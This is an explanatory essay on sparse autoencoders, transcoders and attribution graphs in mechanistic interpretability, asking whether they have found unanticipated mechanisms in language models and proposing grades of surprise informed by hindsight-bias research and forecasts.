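# Have sparse dictionaries revealed mechanisms in neural networks that nobody anticipated?

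## What a sparse dictionary is and how a finding comes out of one

A sparse dictionary is a learned set of directions that researchers use to split a neural network's internal activity into parts, only a few of which are active at once. Each part is called a latent, or in many papers a feature. The technique belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs, and since 2023 researchers have applied it mostly to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Training produces the latents without anyone specifying which concepts to look for, and a person then tries to say which concept, if any, each one tracks. The method has therefore long seemed a promising way to discover things researchers would not have thought to test. Judging whether it has done so requires looking at individual findings and understanding how they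 are made.

### Activations and superposition

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It represents each token as a long list of numbers, which it revises layer by layer. The numbers at one place in the network are called activations, and together they form a vector. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which two kinds of component revise these lists. Attention moves information between token positions, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately, using simple units called neurons. Both add their results to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

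Researchers can record all these numbers, but a single neuron rarely stands for a single thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called "polysemantic".

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties of its input than it has dimensions. In a space of n dimensions, only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each property its own direction, although when one property is present, others look faintly present too. This interference seldom does much harm if most properties are absent from most inputs. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues,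 2022) showed the effect in tiny networks that had only two dimensions to represent five artificial properties. When the properties were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon. Neurons are the axes of such a space, and the stored directions need not line up with them, so one neuron can respond to several properties.

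*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, still gives this account, provided that the properties are sparse and the network can tolerate some interference. The account is probably incomplete. Bricken and colleagues describe a case with one on-off neuron and four equally likely, mutually exclusive inputs, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires for only one input, the prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.7. Training therefore favours a neuron that fires for two inputs, even though nothing is in superposition.

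### The sparse autoencoder

If each activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set, we should be able to recover the set from many examples. Mathematicians had studied this problem, called sparse dictionary learning, for decades. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues brought the sparse autoencoder (SAE), now the standard tool, to language models in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), building on an earlier report by Lee Sharkey and others. Bricken and colleagues published soon afterwards and credit them.

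An SAE is a small network that researchers train separately from the model under study. Its encoder turns an activation vector **x** into a list of latent strengths **c**:

$$\mathbf{c} = \mathrm{ReLU}(M\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b})$$

The matrix M has one row per latent, **b** is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of directions, where **f**ᵢ is row i of M:

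$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = M^{T}\mathbf{c} = \sum_i c_i\,\mathbf{f}_i$$

Training adjusts M and **b** to make the following loss small over millions or billions of activation vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|\mathbf{c}\|_1$$

The squared distance is the reconstruction loss. The sparsity penalty is the sum of the latent strengths times a constant α, which the researcher sets. The penalty pushes most strengths to zero. Every row of M has length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty just by lengthening the directions.

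A toy case with three dimensions and four latents shows the arithmetic. Let **x** = (2, 0.6, 0.8), and let the directions be **f**₁ = (1, 0, 0), **f**₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8), **f**₃ = (−0.28, 0.96, 0) and **f**₄ = (−0.6, 0, 0.8). The dot products of **x** with these directions are 2, 1, 0.016 and −0.56. Adding an offset of −0.1 to each product and applying ReLU gives strengths of 1.9, 0.9, 0 and 0, so two latents are active. The offset removes the 0.016, which is interference. The decoder returns 1.9**f**₁ + 0.9**f**₂ = (1.9, 0.54, 0.72), with a squared error of 0.02. The strengths sum to 2.8, so with α = 0.01 the total loss is 0.02 + 0.01 × 2.8 = 0.048.

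The loss has no term for meaning. Researchers found empirically that latents often match concepts, and this result depends on settings they choose, such as the number of latents and the method of enforcing sparsity. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons, and focused on one with 4,096. Some later SAEs drop the sparsity penalty and keep only the k strongest latents for each input.

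### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE describes what is present at one place in the network. It does not describe how the network computed it, because between one SAE and the next lies an MLP with its own tangle of neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, changed the training target to get around this. A transcoder reads the input of an MLP and learns to predict its output:

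$$\mathcal{L}_{TC}(\mathbf{x}) = \|\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) - \mathrm{TC}(\mathbf{x})\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

Here **z** holds the latent strengths, and each latent has an encoder vector that determines when it is active and a decoder vector that it adds to the output. The direct effect of an earlier latent on a later one at the same token is the earlier latent's strength times the dot product of its decoder vector with the later one's encoder vector. The dot product is the same for every input. An experiment on one sentence might show that a latent for Polish surnames activates some later latent, but leave open whether a latent for English surnames would do the same. The dot products for the two can be compared directly. Changing the target did not seem to make the latents much harder to interpret. When Dunefsky and colleagues inspected 50 latents of each kind without knowing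 which was which, they could interpret 41 from the transcoder and 38 from the SAE.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A latent in their cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The predicted output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over the latents a of every layer up to it:

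$$\hat{\mathbf{y}}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,\mathbf{a}^{\ell'}$$

This shortens the chains a person has to read. On a prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a path of seven successive Copenhagen latents. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into latents at the first layer.

With a trained CLT, researchers can draw an attribution graph for a single prompt. They run the model and record its activations, then build a substitute in which CLT latents stand in for the MLP neurons. The substitution is imperfect: for the largest CLT on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with 30 million latents, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. To make up the difference they add "error nodes", which carry whatever the latents failed to reproduce. They also freeze the attention patterns (how strongly each token position draws on each earlier one) and the normalisation factors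 at the values from that run. The substitute now matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the direct effects between latents are linear. An arrow from latent s to latent t has the weight

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where a is the strength of the source and w the combined weight of all direct paths. The arrows into a latent add up to its total input before the activation threshold.

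A raw graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt. A pruning algorithm keeps the nodes and arrows that most influence the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about 80% of the explained behaviour. The pruned graph is still too large to take in, so the researchers group latents by hand. For instance, in a prompt that calls for an acronym, three latents respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts. The researchers combine them into one box in the diagram because only the word's first letter matters there.

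Each simplification leaves something out of the graph. When a text that has mentioned Aunt Sally reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally" because attention finds the name that followed "Aunt" earlier. With attention frozen, the graph shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". Error nodes have no incoming arrows. When a request for malware was written in scrambled capitals, these nodes made up nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace why the model refused. By default, the graph also omits latents that another part of the network has switched off.

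The shortcuts that make CLTs readable can also make them misleading. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a Boolean toy model whose computation is known, that a CLT can rewrite a computation of several steps as a sum of single steps, and that common sparsity penalties can encourage this. The graph would then match the model's behaviour but misstate how the model produces it. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

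### From a dictionary to a claim

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used attribution graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Their introductory example shows the whole process on a small scale. The prompt is "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The researchers chose this prompt to find out whether the model first works out "Texas" or has memorised the answer.

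They computed the graph and labelled each latent by looking at the texts on which it is active. They then sorted the latents into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The resulting diagram has a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin, and a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin. At this point the diagram was a hypothesis about the substitute, so they tested it by intervening on the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

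People made choices at almost every point, including which model and prompt to study, how large a dictionary to train, which latents to group together and which parts of the graph to omit as uninteresting. The labels are perhaps the least reliable part. Cunningham and colleagues scored theirs automatically, by having one language model describe a latent and then predict its activity on new text from the description alone. For the first five latents in one dictionary, the correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from −0.11 to 0.57. Ameisen and colleagues relied mainly on human labels, and acknowledge many labelling mistakes even in arithmetic, where they could check the answer.

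The interventions involve judgement too. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any effects, which is a safeguard, but Ameisen and colleagues typically tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some agreement with the graph is also automatic, because the procedure holds activations before the chosen layer at values that must fit the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, which seems right.

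They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried, and they call the published cases "undoubtedly a biased sample". A successful case is good evidence that a mechanism operates on a particular prompt, but weak evidence about how common the mechanism is. When a graph is legible, a trained reader can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and get the overall picture in an hour or two, not counting follow-up tests. The open-source package *circuit-tracer* now lets others compute, annotate and test such graphs.

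### The rival tools

A dictionary is one of several ways to learn what a network is doing, and most of the others take fewer resources. The oldest in common use is the probe, a simple classifier trained on activations labeled for a particular concept. To test whether a model represents that a name belongs to a basketball player, researchers collect names of players and non-players, record the model's activations, and fit a logistic regression. A probe can use everything in the activations, including whatever an SAE fails to reconstruct, but researchers have to think of the concept before they can train a probe for it.

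Prompting needs no access to the model's internals. A researcher can ask a model whether a text contains some concept, instruct it to behave in a certain way, or vary a question and see how the answers change. Because developers train chatbots to follow instructions, prompting is often hard to beat when the researcher already knows what to ask for.

Data search means looking for the cause of a behaviour in training data or model outputs, again without reading activations. The simplest method is for a person to read transcripts. To search more text, researchers have a language model label it for properties such as toxicity, or use embeddings (vectors that place similar texts close together) to find related examples. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that labelling by language model is expensive and sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and that ordinary embeddings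 give little idea of why two texts are similar. Data search can turn up surprises, since a reader may notice a pattern that nobody had listed.

Researchers steer a model by adding a direction to its activations while it runs, to see how the output changes. When Anthropic strengthened a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, the chatbot mentioned the bridge in its answers. Researchers can also compute a direction without a dictionary, from the difference between activations on two contrasting sets of texts.

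Activation patching takes activations from one run and puts them into another. Cunningham and colleagues used it on sentences in which Alice and Bob go to a store and Alice gives a snack to someone, where the model should answer "Bob". They ran a variant with Vanessa in Bob's place, saved its latent strengths, and then ran the original sentence while moving selected latents to the saved values:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + \sum_{j \in F}(\bar{c}_j - c_j)\,\mathbf{f}_j$$

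F is the set of latents under test, and the bar marks values from the Vanessa run. If the answer shifts towards "Vanessa", those latents carry the name. The same test works without a dictionary, on neurons, attention heads or whole layers. Researchers can therefore use steering and patching instead of a dictionary, and they also use them to check claims made with one.

### Problems nobody had thought to test for

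The case for preferring a dictionary to these tools goes back to the superposition work. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never deliberately deceive or manipulate, but thought it unclear how anyone could show this. They thought that a complete list of the properties a network represents, which probes do not provide, was a promising step towards showing it and might also catch safety problems that were "unknown unknowns".

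Later results have narrowed that ambition. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs helped to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, and got a negative result. In an exchange that the interpretability researcher Sam Marks copied into the comments on their post, a team member recalled the early hopes that SAEs would find unknown unknowns, represent them crisply, and ideally decompose the network completely. The team had tested the crispness and completeness. The team member added that finding unknown unknowns "remains promising" but is a weaker claim on its own. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) make that weaker claim the main argument for the method. They grant that simpler tools do better when the concept is known beforehand, but argue that dictionaries are most useful when it is not.

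## How to judge whether a finding was unanticipated

Peng and colleagues call a concept known if it is an input to a task, as when a researcher asks whether a text mentions dogs. A concept is unknown if it is an output, as when a researcher asks which concepts predict how many readers a news headline gets. Nobody has to name an output concept in advance, but somebody may still have suspected it. To judge whether a finding was unanticipated, we therefore have to check what people had written or believed before the result.

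### Unanticipated by whom?

Researchers' own surprise is the easiest kind to learn about, because they often mention it. But it depends on what they have read, and they have an incentive to report it because a surprising result makes for a better paper.

The field's written record is a firmer standard, because papers, blog posts and forum comments have dates that anyone can check. But researchers leave many hunches unpublished, particularly inside companies, so a finding missing from the record may have surprised few specialists. The record is also large and full of speculation, so a determined search will turn up a sentence that resembles almost any result.

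Ideally, a well-informed forecaster would have put a probability on the finding beforehand. This rarely happens, so the grades defined here are based mainly on the written record, with authors' reactions and forecasts as supporting evidence. An earlier passage counts as anticipating the finding if it named the phenomenon or proposed a test for it, but not if it only made a general remark that models probably contain strange mechanisms.

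### Four grades

Suppose that researchers train a dictionary on a language model that can put a list of surnames in alphabetical order. (The model and everything about it are invented.)

A finding is *expected* if earlier work had stated it or tested for it. For example, if several groups had already used probes to show that the model represents the first letter of each name, latents for first letters are expected. They are some evidence that the dictionary works, but add little to what we know about the model.

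An *open question settled* is a finding that decides between answers already under discussion. For example, one group might argue that a model compares names two at a time and another that it gives each name a rank, and an attribution graph might then show the ranks. The result could surprise half the field, even though both answers had already been proposed. Whether a model chooses its rhymes ahead of time was this kind of open question before Lindsey and colleagues studied it in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

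An *unexpected detail* is a new step or part of a phenomenon that people already knew about or suspected. For example, everyone may already agree on the ranks when the dictionary reveals a latent that makes the model file "McAllister" as if it were "MacAllister", as some library catalogues do.

In an *unexpected finding*, neither the phenomenon nor its mechanism appears in any earlier record. Suppose the model moves dead people towards the end of the list because a latent for obituaries lowers their rank. This would be an unexpected finding if nobody had previously noticed the behaviour or suggested anything that would produce it.

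A finding's grade depends on its wording. For example, "the model represents properties of names" was expected, but nobody predicted that one particular latent would respond to "McAllister". The fairest wording is the claim that the researchers' tests support, not broadened to sound familiar or narrowed to sound new. The grades don't measure importance, so an expected finding about deception could matter far more than an unexpected one about surnames.

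### Surprise in bits

If a forecaster gave a result the probability p before it came in, the surprise in bits is

$$S = \log_2 \frac{1}{p}$$

Each halving of the probability adds one bit of surprise. In the surname case, a forecaster might give 50% to ranks, 45% to comparing names in pairs and 5% to anything else. If the graph shows ranks, the surprise is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. If it shows neither ranks nor comparison in pairs, the surprise is log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits.

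This measure also gives higher scores to more specific findings, which can mislead. If the field had been debating twenty mechanisms with a probability of 5% each, confirming any of them would carry 4.3 bits of surprise. The result would still only settle an open question, because somebody had already proposed that mechanism. An unanticipated finding is one the forecaster had covered only under "anything else", with no particular mechanism in mind.

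A low prior probability is also a reason for doubt. A claim with a prior probability of 5% reaches 50% only if the evidence is at least 19 times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false. Surprising interpretations of latents therefore need better tests than unsurprising ones.

### Hindsight bias

People judge how surprising a finding was after they have learned it, and they tend to underestimate the surprise. Psychologists now call this hindsight bias. Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted in 2003) reports the classic experiments on it.

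In the first experiment, students read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probabilities of four possible outcomes. One group read only the description. Four other groups also read a last sentence that presented one outcome as true, a different one for each group. Students who were not told an outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, and those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind across four events. In every one, students who had read that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability on average than students who were not told an outcome. The difference ranged from 3.6 to 23.4 percentage points, with a mean of 10.8.

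Asking people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In the second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and tried to answer as they would have without it, but knowing it still raised the probability they gave it by an average of 9.2 points. In the third, 94 students guessed what other, uninformed students had answered. Those who knew an outcome put its probability 8.7 points higher than those who did not. Fischhoff also describes a study in which people predicted events just before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. When they later tried to recall their estimates, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

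Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed relevant. One sentence in the war story was about British officers who became cautious only after some defeats. Readers who weren't told the outcome rated its relevance 4.28 on a seven-point scale, while readers told that the British had won rated it 5.78. Hindsight can distort a literature search in the same way. Once we know that the surname model demotes dead people, a passing remark about obituaries in an old paper starts to look like a prediction.

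Some change of mind is legitimate. Fischhoff and Beyth describe an urn of red and blue balls in unknown proportions, from which someone has drawn two of each. If the next ball is blue, the probability of blue should rise above 50%. Similarly, discovering a mechanism in one model should make us think it more likely in others, but this doesn't mean we would have predicted it in the first.

The evidence for hindsight bias is good but not uniform. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants and a standardised effect of 0.60, but two later attempts failed. Slovic and Fischhoff found in 1977 that people also find the results of scientific experiments less surprising once they have seen them. Chen and colleagues replicated this with 608 participants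 and an effect of 0.40, according to FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises*.

Researchers looking back on their own work may be a different case. Mark Rubin discusses a survey of 351 conference poster presenters by Blank and colleagues. How expected the presenters said their results were had no relation to whether they had registered their research plans in advance (r = −0.01). The survey relied on self-reports, but it counts against the idea that writing down a plan is enough to protect researchers from hindsight bias.

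If the laboratory results carry over to judgments about language models, hindsight makes findings seem substantially less surprising. In Fischhoff's first experiment, being told an outcome roughly doubled the odds people assigned to it, and the increase was larger for unlikely outcomes. With doubled odds, a finding that deserved a probability of 5% beforehand would seem to have deserved about 9.5%, and its surprise would fall from 4.3 bits to 3.4. Slovic and Fischhoff reduced the effect by making people consider how the research could have turned out differently. Someone grading a dictionary finding can do this by first listing the answers that specialists would have given.

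### Casper's forecasts

A dated forecast avoids the problem. Few exist for sparse dictionaries, and the best documented are by Stephen Casper, a critic of much interpretability research. On 5 May 2024 he published probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do, and he scored them the day the paper came out (Casper, 2024, *EIS XIII*).

Casper gave a 99% chance to experiments in which people look at the texts that activate a latent and judge whether they make sense. He gave 95% to edits of the model on convenient examples, and 80% to a hand-picked proof of concept for a useful type of task. The other seven items got between 5% and 25%, including finding and fixing a harmful behaviour (25%), using an SAE to detect anomalies (15%), and finding and fixing a novel bug that the SAE's training data did not represent (5%). He judged that the paper, which was about Claude 3 Sonnet,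 did the first three and none of the others.

He then scored the paper, awarding 1 − p points for each thing it did and −p for each thing it did not do. If o is 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}(o_i - p_i) = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

This is the number of achievements minus the number he expected, so it measures how the paper did against his expectations and is little evidence of his skill as a forecaster. That skill looks considerable, since everything he put above 50% happened and nothing he put below 50% did. If we treat the ten items as independent, the actual outcomes carried about 2 bits of surprise under his probabilities, compared with the average of about 5 that those probabilities implied.

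The marking took some judgment. One commenter asked why the paper's steering examples did not count as a practical task. Casper replied that he had counted them as the paper's third success, but that Anthropic had chosen edits that suited the method and had not compared them with other ways of changing a model. A Manifold prediction market, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, widened the question to what anyone would publicly achieve by 26 May 2025 on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved to "no".

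However, Casper forecast kinds of achievement, and none of his items named a mechanism that an SAE might reveal. His record suggests that a well-informed critic could predict what sort of paper was coming, but we can't get a prior probability for any particular finding from it. The novel bug was the item closest to an unknown unknown, and it would have carried 4.3 bits of surprise if it had happened.

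### What a probe could have found

One could also try to establish that a finding was out of reach of other methods by arguing that it could not have come from a probe. Taken strictly, this is false for ordinary SAEs, in which latent i is active exactly when **f**ᵢ·**x** + bᵢ is above zero. A logistic-regression probe estimates the probability that a concept is present as

$$P(\text{concept}\mid\mathbf{x}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+\beta)}}$$

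and this passes 50% exactly when **w**·**x** + β is above zero. If we set **w** = **f**ᵢ and β = bᵢ, the probe and the latent agree on every input. Given enough correct labels, training can find this direction or one close to it. It may even find a better one, since a probe does not have to help reconstruct anything.

The match is only approximate for SAEs that keep the k strongest latents, because whether a latent is on then also depends on the other latents' scores. Suppose k is 1 in the four-latent dictionary from the toy case above. For **x** = (2, 0.6, 0.8), the second latent scores 0.9 but stays off, because the first scores 1.9. For **x** = (0.5, 0.6, 0.8), the second latent again scores 0.9 but comes on, because its score is now the highest. No threshold on the second latent's score can reproduce both results, although a probe may still closely match the latent on typical text.

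Researchers also use attribution graphs to claim that one representation influences another. To show without a dictionary that a Dallas representation leads to a Texas one, they would need a probe for each and an intervention to test whether changing the first changes the second. This is more work, but it is possible once they know what to look for.

The test is therefore whether anyone would have made the labels a probe would need. In the surname model, labels for first letters are easy to make, and many researchers would think of them. Labels for whether the bearer of a name is dead are almost as easy, since an encyclopedia supplies them, but it is hard to imagine anyone making them. If a labelled dataset for the concept existed before the finding, or if the concept was on someone's list of routine safety checks, a probe would probably have found it. A concept that nobody had named is a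 better candidate for a real discovery, though someone reading the model's outputs might still have noticed it without labels.

### Blind and informed re-derivation

The most direct evidence on this point comes from re-derivation, obtaining the same finding by another method. In a blind re-derivation, a second team gets the model, and perhaps a description of the puzzling behaviour, but not the answer. If the team reaches the finding with probes, prompts or a search of the data, the dictionary was unnecessary in that case. In an informed re-derivation, the team knows the answer and shows that another method would have produced it.

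Re-deriving a finding without the dictionary is weak evidence that the dictionary was unnecessary if the team already knew the answer, because knowing it removes most of the search. Suppose 1,000 concepts seem equally worth testing. A team that knows which one matters trains a single probe, while a team that doesn't will train about 500 on average to find it. The informed team also knows which layer to examine and when to stop. Its re-derivation can still confirm that the finding is real and show that people who want to use it no longer need the dictionary.

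Blind tests also have limits. A description of the behaviour can give away part of the answer, and the second team may fail only because it had less time or skill. If the finding is already public, team members may have read about it. A fair test gives both teams the same hints and similar resources.

### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers draw a similar distinction between predicting a fact and accommodating it. A theory predicts a fact if it yields the fact without having been built to fit it, and accommodates the fact if someone built the theory to fit it. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers have argued over whether predicted facts support a theory more strongly than accommodated ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) sets out the dispute.

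A thought experiment by Patrick Maher supports giving more weight to correct predictions than to accounts of known results. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites the results and predicts that the next will be heads. Another person names all 100 results before any flip, and the first 99 prove right. Most of us would trust the second person about the last flip. The chance of guessing all 99 correctly is one in 2⁹⁹, so this person very probably has a reliable method, whereas reciting known results is no evidence of one. Similarly, a blind re-derivation of a finding is better evidence of a reliable method than an informed one, which is closer to reciting known results.

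Marc Lange's reply to Maher applies here too. If the 99 flips simply alternate between tails and heads, we trust both people about equally, because anyone who looks can see the pattern. Likewise, if ten transcripts make a model's odd habit obvious, finding the habit again by reading transcripts is fairly good evidence that the dictionary was unnecessary, even if the person doing so already knew about it.

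Other philosophers deny that data support a theory more when the theory predicted them than when it was built to fit them. John Stuart Mill thought it strange that scientists should care about prediction, and John Maynard Keynes called its virtue "altogether imaginary". Keynes argued that theories proposed in advance usually have other grounds behind them, and that the extra support comes from those grounds. Colin Howson gives an example in which fitting a theory to the data is harmless. Someone draws many tickets from an urn, replacing each one, and estimates the share of black tickets from the draws. The estimate is chosen to fit the data, and the data still support it very well.

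These objections seem right about whether a claim is true, since that cannot depend on when someone thought of it. They have less force when we are testing a method's ability to find what nobody has yet suspected, because what its users knew beforehand is then part of the evidence.

Elie Zahar and John Worrall offer a more useful criterion than timing for judging whether an individual finding is true. Zahar argued that a fact people already knew can still count as novel for a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. His example is Mercury's orbit, which was known when Einstein built general relativity but which, according to Zahar, Einstein did not use. Worrall asks whether scientists needed the fact to set an adjustable part of the theory. For example, the wave theory of light does not specify the wavelength of sodium light, but a scientist can calculate it from the bright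 and dark fringes in an experiment. Those fringes support that value only if we already have other reasons to accept the wave theory. If the theory with that value then correctly predicts the result of another experiment, that result supports the theory itself.

Researchers can also adjust how they label, group and prune an attribution graph, so an intervention on the real model is stronger evidence than a diagram that fits the graph it came from. The intervention is weaker evidence if researchers pick the layer by the size of the effect, because the layer is then something else they have adjusted.

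Searching a large dictionary adds to the problem because some latents will fit a given story by chance. Deborah Mayo holds that a test supports a claim only if the claim would probably have failed it if false. She discusses a study that compared many infant experiences, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits. With so many pairs, some would correlate by chance. Similarly, if only one latent in 100,000 fitted a given story by accident (an assumed rate), a dictionary of 30 million latents would contain 300 accidental matches. A label chosen after such a search needs testing on new text, or with an intervention that could count against it.

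## Surprises from reading through lists of latents, 2023 and 2024

Researchers can look for surprises in a dictionary by reading through its latents and reporting whatever they did not expect. Two early Anthropic papers did this. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer language model in October 2023, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues studied Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* in May 2024. Both models are long out of date, but the papers contain some of the earliest claims that a dictionary had revealed something nobody would have looked for.

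### Three latents for one kind of text

Base64 is a way of writing any computer data, such as an image in an email, with only 64 characters: capital and small letters, the ten digits, + and /. In the dictionary with 512 latents, Bricken and colleagues found one latent that seemed to be active on all base64 text. In the dictionary with 4,096 latents, they found three, each active on only part of this text. They discuss this split among the latents that at first "seemed like Bugs".

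Two of the three were easy to explain. One was active mainly on letters and the other mainly on digits, and the digit latent gave much less support to another digit as the next token. The tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a single-digit token implies that a non-digit comes next.

The third latent followed no obvious rule. The first clue was a token it responded to strongly, ICAgICAg, which is base64 for six spaces. In ASCII, the standard numbering of English letters, digits and punctuation, a space is number 32. Three spaces make 24 binary digits, which base64 regroups into four sixes:

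$$00100000\;\,00100000\;\,00100000 \;\to\; 001000\;\,000010\;\,000000\;\,100000 \;\to\; 8,\,2,\,0,\,32 \;\to\; \text{ICAg}$$

The researchers therefore suspected that the third latent responded to base64 that encodes readable text. To test this, they decoded the texts on which each of the three latents was most active. Base64 is decoded in groups of four characters, and an excerpt can begin in the middle of a group, so they picked the stretch of each excerpt that gave the most printable characters. The top examples for the third latent contained stretches that decoded to ASCII text, while none of the top examples for the other two did.

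This is reasonable evidence about the latent's strongest activations, but it leaves out the weaker ones. For a latent that responds to Arabic script, the same team checked the whole range of activations. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens where that latent was strongly active but only 25% of those where it was barely active, a difference that the top examples alone would not have shown.

The test also doesn't show that the model decodes anything. Every ASCII character has a number below 128, so its eight binary digits begin with a zero. This limits each of the first three characters in a base64 group to 32 possibilities instead of 64. The first, for example, must be a capital letter or one of a to f. Random base64 meets all three restrictions in one group out of eight, and in four consecutive groups only once in 4,096 times. The latent may simply be responding to character patterns like these.

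A latent for base64 was expected, because Anthropic had already found a base64 neuron in models with a different design. The concept turned up so reliably that the team used it to check whether a dictionary had trained properly. The unexpected detail was the distinction between kinds of base64, which the researchers present as a case where the dictionary surprised them.

Training a probe to detect this distinction would have required base64 strings labelled by whether they decode to readable text. A short script could produce thousands of these, so the obstacle was thinking of the distinction. The researchers apparently hadn't, since their formula for scoring how base64-like a string was gave each of the 64 characters the same probability, which treats all base64 as random. A probe trained on labels from that formula would have found base64, but the labels wouldn't have trained it to separate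 the two kinds. Prompting wouldn't have helped either, because a one-layer model is too weak to answer questions about its input.

The number of latents is less informative because it depends on the dictionary as well as the model. It rose from one to three to "many more" as the dictionary size grew from 512 to 4,096 to 16,384. Bricken and colleagues regarded this splitting as a way to study a concept at finer resolution, but later work, including *A is for Absorption* (2024), examined it as a possible defect.

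### State machines and a hundred latents for "the"

Bricken and colleagues also found chains of latents that resemble finite state machines, systems that move between a few states by fixed rules. One latent makes certain tokens more likely, and when one of those tokens appears, it activates another latent or the same one again. A base64 latent, for example, predicts more base64, which keeps it active. Variable names such as ARRAY_MAX_VALUE involve two latents, one active on the capitals and the other on the underscores. Tamil text also involves two, one for each half of a character, because the model usually receives each Tamil character as two tokens. A four-latent system for HTML can produce text like an opening "div" tag, a line break, some tabs and a "span" tag.

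The researchers call these chains one of the most striking things they saw. They also point out that each latent learned separately to predict what tends to follow its own kind of token, and that the chain appears because real text alternates in that way. Anyone who knew how the model's text was split would expect the model to alternate between the halves of Tamil characters, and counting pairs of tokens in the training data would reveal the same cycle. The dictionary added a way to see which parts of the model handle each step, so "unexpected detail" seems a fair grade. The neat diagrams come from the smallest dictionary, and the HTML system is much more complicated in the dictionary with 4,096 latents.

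Some chains in the larger dictionaries seem to store whole phrases, such as "FITNESS FOR A PARTICULAR PURPOSE" from software licences. Anthropic had already proposed that models memorise text with units that respond to very specific situations, so the mechanism was expected. The researchers were somewhat surprised that a model with only 512 neurons could store anything so specific.

They were also struck by how many latents were for common words in particular contexts. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred that responded mainly to "the", including separate ones for "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics. They write that these were "not what we expected to find". Earlier work had reported latents or neurons of this type, so only the quantity was new, and the training method may have caused some of it. If a model stores "the" and "physics" as two perpendicular directions, each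 with strength 1, an SAE with a latent for each incurs a sparsity penalty of 2α. With one latent pointing along their sum, the penalty is only √2α, or about 1.4α, for the same reconstruction. The penalty can therefore favour a combined latent even if the model stores the two properties separately.

The researchers suspect that the combined latents are at least partly real, because they allow more precise predictions. A model that only adds the effects of "the" and "physics" would favour all words that follow "the" and all physics words, while a combined latent can favour physics nouns specifically. Their experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations, so it is too early to count this as a discovery about the model.

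Another surprise was how often abbreviations for PLOS journals appear in the training data. A latent for "pone", which refers to the journal *PLOS ONE* in citations, was active so often that these abbreviations must make up at least one in 10,000 tokens of the dataset. A word count would have revealed this without a dictionary.

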